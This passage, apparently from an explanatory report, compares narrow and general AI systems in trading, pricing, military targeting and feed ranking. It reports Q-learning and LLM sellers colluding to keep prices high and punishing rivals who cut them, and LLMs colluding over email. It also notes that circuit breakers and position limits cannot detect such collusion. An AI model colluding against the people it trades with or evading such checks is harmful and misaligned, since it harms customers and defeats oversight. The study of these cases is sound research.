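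Other people lose in two ways. Whoever sells to the cartel gets a worse price, and the price reflects less of what the traders know, closing only half the gap to the asset's true value instead of two thirds. Holding the price impact fixed somewhat overstates the cartel's advantage. If the firm that sets prices adjusts to how cautiously the two are trading, a cartel can earn at most about 6% more than competitors, instead of 12.5%.

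#### Two routes to the same profit

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning programs into a richer version of this market. The programs received only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and they could not communicate. They still earned more than they would have under competition across a wide range of conditions, and they did so in two different ways.

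The first route is the learned punishment that Calvano and colleagues had found in pricing. When the price moves much further than it would if all the programs were trading cautiously, they start trading aggressively, and profits fall for all of them. This works only if the programs can detect cheating from the price. When there is a lot of random trading, a program can't tell whether a rival or chance caused a price jump. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders could not sustain a cartel by punishment in such a market.

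The programs held back in those markets anyway. Dou and colleagues call this second route "artificial stupidity", because it comes from a shared error in learning. Aggressive trading earns more on average for a trader whose rivals are cautious, but its results vary more. Suppose cautious trading reliably earns 10, while aggressive trading earns 34 in a lucky period and loses 10 in an unlucky one, for an average of 12. A Q-learner that starts with the correct estimate of 12, and gives its latest result a weight of 10%, updates like this after bad luck:

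new estimate = 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−10) = 9.8

That estimate is below 10, so the program switches to cautious trading. If it rarely tries the aggressive strategy again, it will keep the wrong estimate. Good luck raises the estimate to 14.2, so the program keeps trading aggressively, and later results bring the estimate back down. From 14.2, two unlucky periods are enough to end the strategy. Because the effect of bad luck tends to be permanent and that of good luck temporary, the program ends up looking averse to risk, although nobody gave it that preference.

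A smaller weight on the latest result makes the estimate less sensitive to bad luck. At 1% instead of 10%, it would take ten unlucky periods in a row to push the estimate below 10. Dou and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, where programs that give the latest result more weight make larger collusive profits.

| | Learned punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little random trading, and prices that reflect information poorly | Much random trading, or prices that reflect information well |
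| What happens to a cheat | Rivals trade aggressively | No learned punishment |
| Effect of less random trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who trade without regard to information about the asset's value | People whose trades are effectively random |

#### Is it really collusion?

The word fits the first route well. The programs have no agreement or intention, but each holds back because the others would make cheating unprofitable, as in a human cartel. The word fits the second route poorly, because only a program's own mistaken estimate keeps it from trading harder, and a competitor with better software could take the profit. People on the other side of the trades lose money either way, but the remedy for the first route is to remove the threat of punishment, and the remedy for the second is to correct the bias in how the programs learn.

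Whether the second route would survive in a real market depends on whether firms would upgrade their algorithms. All the programs in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that firms would have little reason to upgrade, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems inconsistent with how trading firms have behaved. Aldridge describes their race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm pays for faster connections to avoid losing to the others, and competition then removes the gains. Firms would probably compete for better learning algorithms in the same way. However, if many of them bought similar software from the same few suppliers, they might share a bias without knowing it.

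Dou and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept, which doesn't show how common such behaviour is in actual markets. Real markets are moving closer to the conditions for it, since the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Competition law may also be badly prepared for this behaviour, because it mostly targets agreements between people and the algorithms involve no agreement.

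The simulations remove one reason for thinking narrow systems are safe. Q-learning traders with one task, a fixed objective and no model of other people's minds can still learn behavior that would be illegal if their owners had agreed on it.

### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

Financial markets have something that social networks lack, which is a set of automatic brakes. They operate at different points:

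- **Pre-trade limits** block an order before it leaves the broker, for example because it is obviously wrong or would take the firm past a set amount of money at risk.
- **Exchange pauses** stop trading in one product for a few seconds when its price moves too abruptly.
- **Market-wide circuit breakers** stop all share trading after a very large fall.

The pause in the flash crash was of the second kind. Many traders leave "stop" orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level. In a thin market, one such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. If CME's software detects that a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarts with an auction.

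Duffy (2010), the exchange's executive chairman, told the US Senate that just before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. After the pause, it stopped falling and soon began to recover. CME Group credits the pause with bringing buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues leave the question open because trade reports for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 changed at nearly the same moment. The reports had been arriving later and later, and once they were 90 seconds late, they began to carry a label marking them as delayed. The recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause may have been necessary for their return, or it may have been a coincidence.

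It also covered only one product. While the E-mini recovered, many individual shares and funds kept falling, and by 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those twenty minutes earlier. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, testified that the Dow Jones index fell 9.16% from the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker.

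In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to have pre-trade controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and requires their chief executives to certify the controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it. Knight had checks on orders entering the router but no adequate check on orders leaving it. Comparing the two would have exposed 212 orders turning into millions.

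#### Narrow systems or a market that can stop?

These brakes work whether the trader is a person, a simple selling rule or an LLM. A pause works because every order has to pass through a system that somebody controls, and because a few seconds without trading do little harm. Many narrow systems don't meet those conditions. Switching off an insulin pump can injure the patient, and a feed ranker has no obvious equivalent of a six-point drop to trigger a halt.

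An experiment that Aldridge describes supports giving most of the credit to the market's rules. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders that made random bids. With a rule that prevented them from trading at a loss, the market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders. Removing the rule made the market less efficient, though the traders had no strategy in either case.

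Narrowness helps make the gate reliable. Knight's router could send orders only through Knight's connections to the exchanges. It couldn't open an account with another broker or persuade an engineer to raise its limit. An agent with email, a web browser and access to money might be able to do both, which would make a limit at one broker less effective. So a narrow system is easier to contain once someone has built a gate, but narrowness doesn't provide the gate, and Knight's router lacked one.

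Brakes such as circuit breakers and position limits also respond only to sudden harm that shows up in the numbers they track. Two colluding trading programs would never trigger either, because they send smaller orders than competitors would and move the price less. To catch them, a regulator would have to know what prices would have been under competition, which is easy to calculate in a model but very hard in a real market. The obvious remedy, more random trading, would make it harder for the programs to detect and punish cheating, but it could backfire because it also strengthens the learning bias in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

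## What have automated targeting and autonomous weapons shown?

A stock exchange can pause trading for five seconds with little harm, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Narrow military systems have killed people their users did not mean to kill, without needing to reason. In the best-documented cases, a fixed rule or an old database misidentified what was at a location, and people acted on the error without an independent check.

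The evidence is weaker than it is for markets. Regulators can reconstruct a crash order by order, but armies keep most of their records secret, and each side in a war has reasons to mislead.

People use "AI weapons" for three different things:

- **Automated air defence** tracks incoming objects, classifies them, and helps a crew shoot them down or does so itself. The US Patriot missile system is an example.
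- **Targeting software** proposes targets to people, who decide whether to strike. The best known is the US military's Maven.
- **Autonomous weapons** select and strike a target after launch without asking anyone.

Countries have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The treaty would not cover targeting software such as Maven, because the UN definition requires one system to both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept.

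### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Official inquiries in Britain and the United States examined the causes.

A Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, killing both of the jet's crew instantly (The Register, 2004). According to the UK's Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The object had met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence.

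Patriot identified missiles by comparing an object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria that engineers had programmed. *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the British inquiry on why the criteria failed. The engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq.

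The rule led to deaths only in combination with other problems. FlightGlobal reports that the Tornado's IFF system had failed without anyone noticing. The battery's operators were newly trained, and the battery had to work on its own because some of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf.

A classifier can be very reliable and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if real threats are rare. Suppose 20,000 friendly flights come within range of Patriot batteries. One in 10,000 of them has a broken IFF system and happens to descend like a missile. The enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile, which the system recognises. Then:

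share of alarms that are friendly aircraft = 2 false alarms ÷ (2 false alarms + 1 real missile) = 67%

With 100 real missiles, the share would be 2%. The same criteria can therefore be reasonable in one war and too risky in another, and a system with fixed criteria can't detect the difference. This problem is more dangerous in systems that warn of nuclear attack.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third case, a battery mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News.

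#### Would more human control have helped?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but according to SpaceNews's account of the public summary, the panel found that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

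The Tornado case suggests that the last two problems matter more than the first. A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado, but almost everything they knew about it came from the system that had misclassified it, and they believed they had moments to live. A greater role for operators would have helped only if they had had another source of information, such as a link to other radars, and enough time to consult it.

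The panel nevertheless called Patriot a substantial success. The batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a task no person could do by eye. Two of the about eleven objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone footage, among other things. The software company Palantir built the programme's main tool, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one screen so officers can choose targets faster.

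Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used its records to look for a change after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven at a base there. The method is a simple comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the ratios follow:

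| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19 or so. The change in the last row, from about 9 of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153, is also small enough to be due to chance.

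Maven could have contributed to this without making any mistakes. It is meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, and more strikes at the same error rate kill more civilians. Volume multiplied the losses from Knight Capital's router in the same way.

But other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, US forces needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, as Democracy Now! explains. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

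The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the strict rules and the loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would hold the rules roughly constant and partly separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes firm conclusions almost impossible, according to the article in The Intercept.

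Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. The US military's Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty International alleged the same day that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports. Defence officials confirmed the five strikes but disagreed about who had died in them.

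Because of the confounders, the figures don't show that Maven killed civilians. The confounders could also hide a benefit, so the figures are only weak evidence against the claim that Maven protected civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

#### A correct detection in Barisha

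An image-recognition model can work as intended and still contribute to a disaster, as one strike shows. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

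A passenger, who gave his name as Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle near the compound. But the commander needed to know whether the people in it were a threat, and the detection was a proxy for that. Without it, the men would probably have driven past unnoticed.

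Other detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny reports, again from Manson's book, that the first Maven models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so those figures may not apply there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there, presumably meaning risks to the military.

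### Drones that choose their own targets

In Somalia and Syria, a person approved each strike. Two sets of reports from 2026 describe drones in Ukraine that killed people without that approval.

The earlier attack took place in 2024 near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar but became public only in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays New Scientist's interview with the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones to the front to search for targets and attack whatever they found. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed". The drones had no radio link, so nobody could watch the video or call them off.

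Ukrainian forces later flew human-piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck. The account depends on one manufacturer with an interest in the product, and on deaths inferred afterwards, but it describes a deliberate test, so it is better evidence than a guess from wreckage. Ukraine bans drones that choose human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, but officials at the same event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax its rules.

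#### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. An expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

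Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and use image recognition to pick out a propane tank there. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded beside it.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation behind both accounts, lists the reasons for thinking that nobody was steering:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
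- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, with terrain images for navigation.
- Unencrypted code on the computer showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

The deaths are well established, and so is the hardware, since Nvidia confirmed the model from reporters' photographs. It is less certain that this drone was autonomous. The evidence comes from one side of the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones. A drone with no antenna could also be flying a fixed route without selecting a target. The code rules that out, but only Ukrainian experts seem to have examined it.

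If the investigators are right, the drone's choice of target did not directly cause these deaths, because the drone hit an obstacle before reaching a tank. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but might equally have hit the propane tanks, with people close by. The greatest risk to civilians came from a person's decision to attack a gas station in a city.

Autonomy mattered more for correction, because once the drone was in the air, nobody could redirect it or call off the attack if people appeared. An operator may accept this because a drone that needs no radio link is very hard to jam. Neither army yet uses the technology widely. According to Meduza, the only image recognition in large-scale use locks a drone onto a target that an operator has already chosen.

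#### Who is responsible?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law is poorly suited to such cases. Prosecutors under international criminal law look for a person who intended a specific attack, but the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a category of object and never saw who was standing near it. A commander is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted for launching a drone that kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

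Others hold that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for what it does and for taking precautions beforehand. That seems right for Zaporizhzhia, since anyone would expect people to be at a gas station. It is less convincing for a drone that searches a wide area for hours.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that learning systems adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers didn't foresee. Nothing known about these drones fits that description. Their target categories were set before launch, and the danger was that they could not adapt when something unexpected got in the way. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether.

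### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a school day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during US strikes on Iran.

Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175 or more. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The figures may be compatible, since the first counts everyone and the second only children. Human Rights Watch checked lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets, according to *Iran* (2026), its statement on the attack. These checks confirm that many people died, but not the exact number.

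The New York Times reported in March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. US forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards next to the school, whose building had once belonged to the base. Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how the data stayed wrong:

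1. The United States had listed the building as a naval facility, and it later became a school.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool.
3. That tool had no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note.
4. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database.
5. Before the strike, planners used images that were seven years old.

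The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Target vetting, an optional procedure, checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it in this case. Knight Capital had a similar gap, because its trading limit was not connected to its automated trading system.

#### Did AI select the school?

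The public accounts differ. The US military was using Maven in this war, with Anthropic's LLM Claude inside it, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The school was hit that same day. According to The Decoder's headline, the military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed the note about the school.

The findings that Human Rights Watch describes involve only the officers who created the coordinates and an agency database that was out of date. Neither account states whether Maven or Claude proposed the school. Human Rights Watch has asked Congress to investigate what role AI and automated systems play in choosing targets.

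Three explanations fit what is known. Planners may have taken the building from an old database without using AI. Maven or Claude may have suggested it from the same database, and officers may then have prepared the coordinates. Or AI may have had no part in choosing the school but produced so many other targets that staff had less time to check this one. Only the military's records for this target could show which is right.

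In all three, the false database entry is enough to explain the error. A perfect reasoner that knew only that entry would also have concluded that the building was a naval facility.

### Could a system that reads context have caught the error?

An LLM could have caught the mistake if someone had given it access to the right information. It can read an analyst's free-text note and recognise that "now a school" contradicts "naval facility". General systems have an advantage over narrow ones here, because conventional software can't easily do this with notes written in many different ways.

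But much of the job didn't require anything so advanced. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target data with public services such as Google Maps and flagging mismatches for a person to examine. A simple program could check whether a public map shows a school at a set of coordinates. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would also have helped, and would have required no AI.

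The military already had a general model, Claude, in its targeting system, but this did not prevent the strike. It is not publicly known whether anyone had asked Claude to look for contradictions. If a model proposes targets from a database and then checks them against the same database, the check adds very little, for the same reason that the Patriot crew's approval added little.

#### The effect of speed and volume

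A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs half an hour to check one properly, checking them all would take more than 60 analysts a full eight-hour shift. According to The Decoder, US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, and the Wall Street Journal warned that oversight of such decisions was underfunded. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that even in 2017 it was hard to find people for targeting jobs.

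An automatic check could make this workload manageable. Suppose 1% of 3,000 targets are out of date, and a check catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Targets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 30 | 24 |
| Correct | 2,970 | About 149 |
| Total | 3,000 | About 173 |

Analysts would then have to examine 173 targets instead of 3,000, which would take about 87 hours instead of 1,500. So a large number of targets need not make checking them impractical. But six wrong targets would still get through, and only one in seven flagged targets would actually be wrong, so tired analysts might start dismissing the flags.

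Speed is the harder problem because the check works only if a flag stops the strike until someone has resolved it, and commanders at the start of a war want to hit many targets before the enemy can react. If they let flagged strikes go ahead, better warnings from the model won't prevent mistakes. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Researchers have also begun to use war games to study what happens when a general model makes targeting decisions itself.

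### Can narrow weapons be more discriminating than people?

Supporters of automated weapons argue that these weapons could spare civilians. A machine does not get tired, frightened or vengeful, and it can process more footage than any team of analysts. Because it has no life to protect, its designers can make it wait for a clearer view when a soldier would shoot.

The Tornado shootdown gives this argument some support. The crew fired because they thought a missile was about to kill them, whereas the people in charge of an uncrewed battery could have accepted the risk of waiting. But an automatic system with the same broad criteria would also have fired unless they had designed it to wait.

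There is better evidence that narrow systems can outperform people at particular steps. Examples include Patriot's record against ballistic missiles and Maven's detection of a vehicle that human observers had missed. Neither example shows that the systems are better at telling who or what may lawfully be attacked, which is the kind of discrimination that matters for civilians. Precision doesn't show this either, since the missile at Minab apparently hit the building at the coordinates its users had chosen.

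How well a weapon can discriminate depends heavily on what it has to tell apart. A ballistic missile moves unlike almost anything else in the sky and has nobody on board, so a narrow classifier can do well and its mistakes usually do little harm. The broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles also matched a landing jet. A propane tank can be recognized by its shape, but the people standing beside it can't be identified that way. There may be no visible sign of whether a man in a car is a fighter.

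A fair test would give human analysts and a narrow system the same footage, in which every person and object had already been correctly identified, and count how often each mistook a civilian for a target. A second test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the system, under the same rules of engagement. The Pentagon has the footage and strike records needed for both tests. Until it publishes comparisons like these, the claim that narrow weapons spare civilians has good support only where the target is a machine that looks and moves differently from everything else nearby.

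## What happens when a general model does the same job?

Most of the evidence so far concerns narrow systems on their own, so it can't show whether a general system would do better or worse. In one recent experiment, both kinds of system did the same job in simulated markets. Studies of feeds usually change the objective and the model together, and the best-known war game with language models doesn't include a narrow system.

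### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLMs into the same pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. Each firm's product costs 1 to make. If the two firms compete, both charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each firm's LLM received up to 100 earlier rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself, and then set a new price. The researchers told the LLMs to make as much long-run profit as possible, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. The LLMs could communicate with each other only through prices.

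Pairs of GPT-4 sellers soon settled above the competitive price. With one version of the instructions, their profits came close to a monopolist's. With a second version, which included the point that lower prices increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and profits were 22% above the competitive level.

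Fish and colleagues concluded that fear of a price war was part of what kept prices up. Some of the sellers' notes included warnings against starting one. When the researchers replaced a seller's notes with such a warning and reran the round, the seller charged about 0.04 more. Sellers also tended to lower their prices after a rival did.

This study did not run Q-learners alongside the LLMs, so it has no narrow baseline of its own. But it points to a practical difference, because an LLM doesn't need the training that Q-learners do. Q-learners in this game typically train for around 2.5 million rounds, which would take 285 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train one in a simulation first, but only if the simulation resembled the real market.

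#### Why high prices alone don't show collusion

As with the trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied, a seller might keep its price high because its rivals would punish a cut, or by mistake. Any competitor can exploit a mistaken price by undercutting it. When Fish and colleagues paired a seller using the first instructions with one using the second, the latter seller charged less and earned more.

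Prices that move together aren't proof of a cartel either. A seller that maximizes only this round's profit will also cut its price somewhat after a rival does, because its most profitable price has fallen. Tran and Yu told the model gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current round, so it had no reason to punish its rival for cutting prices. Its prices still followed its rival's about twice as closely as GPT-4's had in the earlier study.

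Part of the disagreement is about what "collusion" means. Fish and colleagues call any outcome above the competitive level "algorithmic collusion" if learning algorithms reach it without people designing it. Tran and Yu use "collusion" only for outcomes that the sellers enforce.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu's audit, from October 2026, tests enforcement directly:

1. The researchers copy a running market, including each seller's history, its notes and the random draws still to come.
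2. In the copy, they make one seller cut its price for a single round, for example by 10%.
3. Both versions continue, and the researchers compare the other seller's prices in the two.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers make one of them charge 1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy, but still 1.81 in the original. The measure is:

response = fall in the rival's price ÷ size of the forced cut

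A response of 0 means the rival ignored the price cut, and 1 means it matched the cut in full. A seller that only maximizes its current profit would typically score 0.3 to 0.4, so only a clearly higher score counts as punishment. Cheating also has to be unprofitable, or at least not clearly profitable.

Unlike the earlier study, this one has a true narrow baseline, because Q-learners played the same pricing game. The table shows some results for pairs of identical sellers. The last three rows are for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small LLM that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning.

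| Seller | Profit above the competitive level | Response to a cut | Does it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 44% | 1.30 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 14%, not statistically significant | 1.01 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 9% | 0.23 | No |
| Small LLM trained against copies of itself | 5% | 0.00 | No |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that copies its last price | 50% | 0.00 | No |
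| Small LLM trained against a rival that cheats | 49% | 1.00 | In 4 of 9 training runs |

The Q-learners punished a rival's price cuts most reliably, but they also cut their own prices sharply when a rival raised its price. They seem to have been reacting to any departure from the usual pattern, including one that would have helped them.

Of the nine LLMs that played from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the others seem to have followed crude rules of thumb. In six of the seven tests of open models that used the researchers' own instructions, multiplying every price and cost by ten changed how competitive the prices were. A sensible strategy shouldn't be affected by this, because it is equivalent to changing the currency.

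The models' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never followed through.

#### Changing the instructions

GPT-5.2's punishment depended on its objective. Tran and Yu restarted one of its cartel-like sessions with the same prices and notes, but told the model that only the current round's profit counted. The notes still included a plan to match price cuts, yet the model's response fell to 0.40, about the same as that of a seller with no interest in punishing.

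Other instructions had less effect. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a rational seller less afraid of future retaliation. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the sellers mentioned price wars more often in their notes. A one-sentence instruction can change a prompted model's objective, but people need to test whether it did.

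#### What training teaches

The trained LLMs are the closest match to the Q-learners. Both had a fixed objective, profit, and learned by trial and error. They differed most in prior knowledge, since a Q-learner begins with none and an LLM has already learned from a huge body of text.

That knowledge didn't help the small model much at first. Before training, it charged about 7.40 for a product that cost 1 to make, and earned 13% of the competitive profit. It then learned whatever its training rivals rewarded:

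- Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup of about half a unit, which happens to be close to the competitive price.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, because any cut came back to hurt it.
- Against a rival that often undercut it, it usually learned to match the cuts.

When paired with copies of themselves, the last two kinds of seller both charged about 2 and earned about 50% more than competing sellers would. But a seller of the second kind could gain by cheating on its copy, whereas in four of nine training runs a seller of the third kind would lose by it. Those sellers had learned to cope with a seller that cheats, and the same behavior enforced high prices between copies, although nobody had trained them to run a cartel.

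The small model never found a more profitable strategy, a costly price war that would have stopped the cheating rival for ten rounds. In each training run it tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn from it. Q-learners try every price, and 49 of 50 learned to wage the war, though they needed 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the small model, only one in 50 did.

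This is some evidence that an LLM's habits can keep it away from strategies that a narrow learner would eventually discover. But the protection is weak. When Tran and Yu made the model respond to cheating with a price war one time in ten, it learned the strategy in all four runs, though mostly for situations like those where they had forced it. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a frontier model might well discover the strategy without being forced to use it.

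#### Which seller is safer?

The comparison is imperfect because the Q-learners chose among 15 prices after millions of rounds of practice, while the prompted LLMs could name any price and played for at most 150 rounds. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that narrow systems are safer in markets. The fully trained Q-learners enforced high prices more reliably than almost all of the LLMs. In the trading game, the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had found also led the Q-learners to earn more than competitive traders would, whereas the prompted LLMs did not.

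General models have an extra risk that this pricing game leaves out. An LLM with email access can write to a competitor, which a Q-learner that only sets prices can't do. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which LLMs used channels like email to collude. Tran and Yu found less cause for concern when they let trading models exchange short messages. One model proposed acting together in about 80% of the messages they examined, but it never threatened its rival or responded when the rival cheated.

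### Ranking a feed by values

Experiments that use LLMs to rank feeds tend to change both the model and the objective. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose the objective. GPT-4o read each post in a user's X feed and rated how strongly it expressed each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and wealth, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system then sorted the posts by a weighted sum, as X does, but it summed these ratings instead of predictions of what the user would do with the post. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a charity appeal rated 5 for caring scores 5, and a boast about a new car, rated 4 for wealth, scores −2.

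The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds from users who could adjust all 19 weights, the average rank correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. At that level, two randomly chosen posts would be in the same order in both rankings 53% of the time.

A random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero, so this figure doesn't show that the new feeds were any good. A blind test gives better evidence. Participants saw a value-ranked feed beside X's and had to say which was which. They were right 76% of the time when the feed promoted one value that mattered to them and 63% when they had set the weights themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. So the weights had a visible effect, but people found it harder to recognize when the weights combined several values. The experiment didn't test whether a value-ranked feed makes people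 happier or better informed over time.

This study compares a new ranking with that of X's narrow ranker, but it can't isolate the effect of the model's breadth because the objective changed too. The two systems also didn't choose posts independently, since X's ranker had already selected every post that GPT-4o rated. Using an LLM made the new objective practical. GPT-4o needed only definitions of the values and two worked examples, whereas a conventional classifier would usually need many labelled posts for each value. GPT-4o's ratings were also slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were.

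#### The same model with opposite objectives

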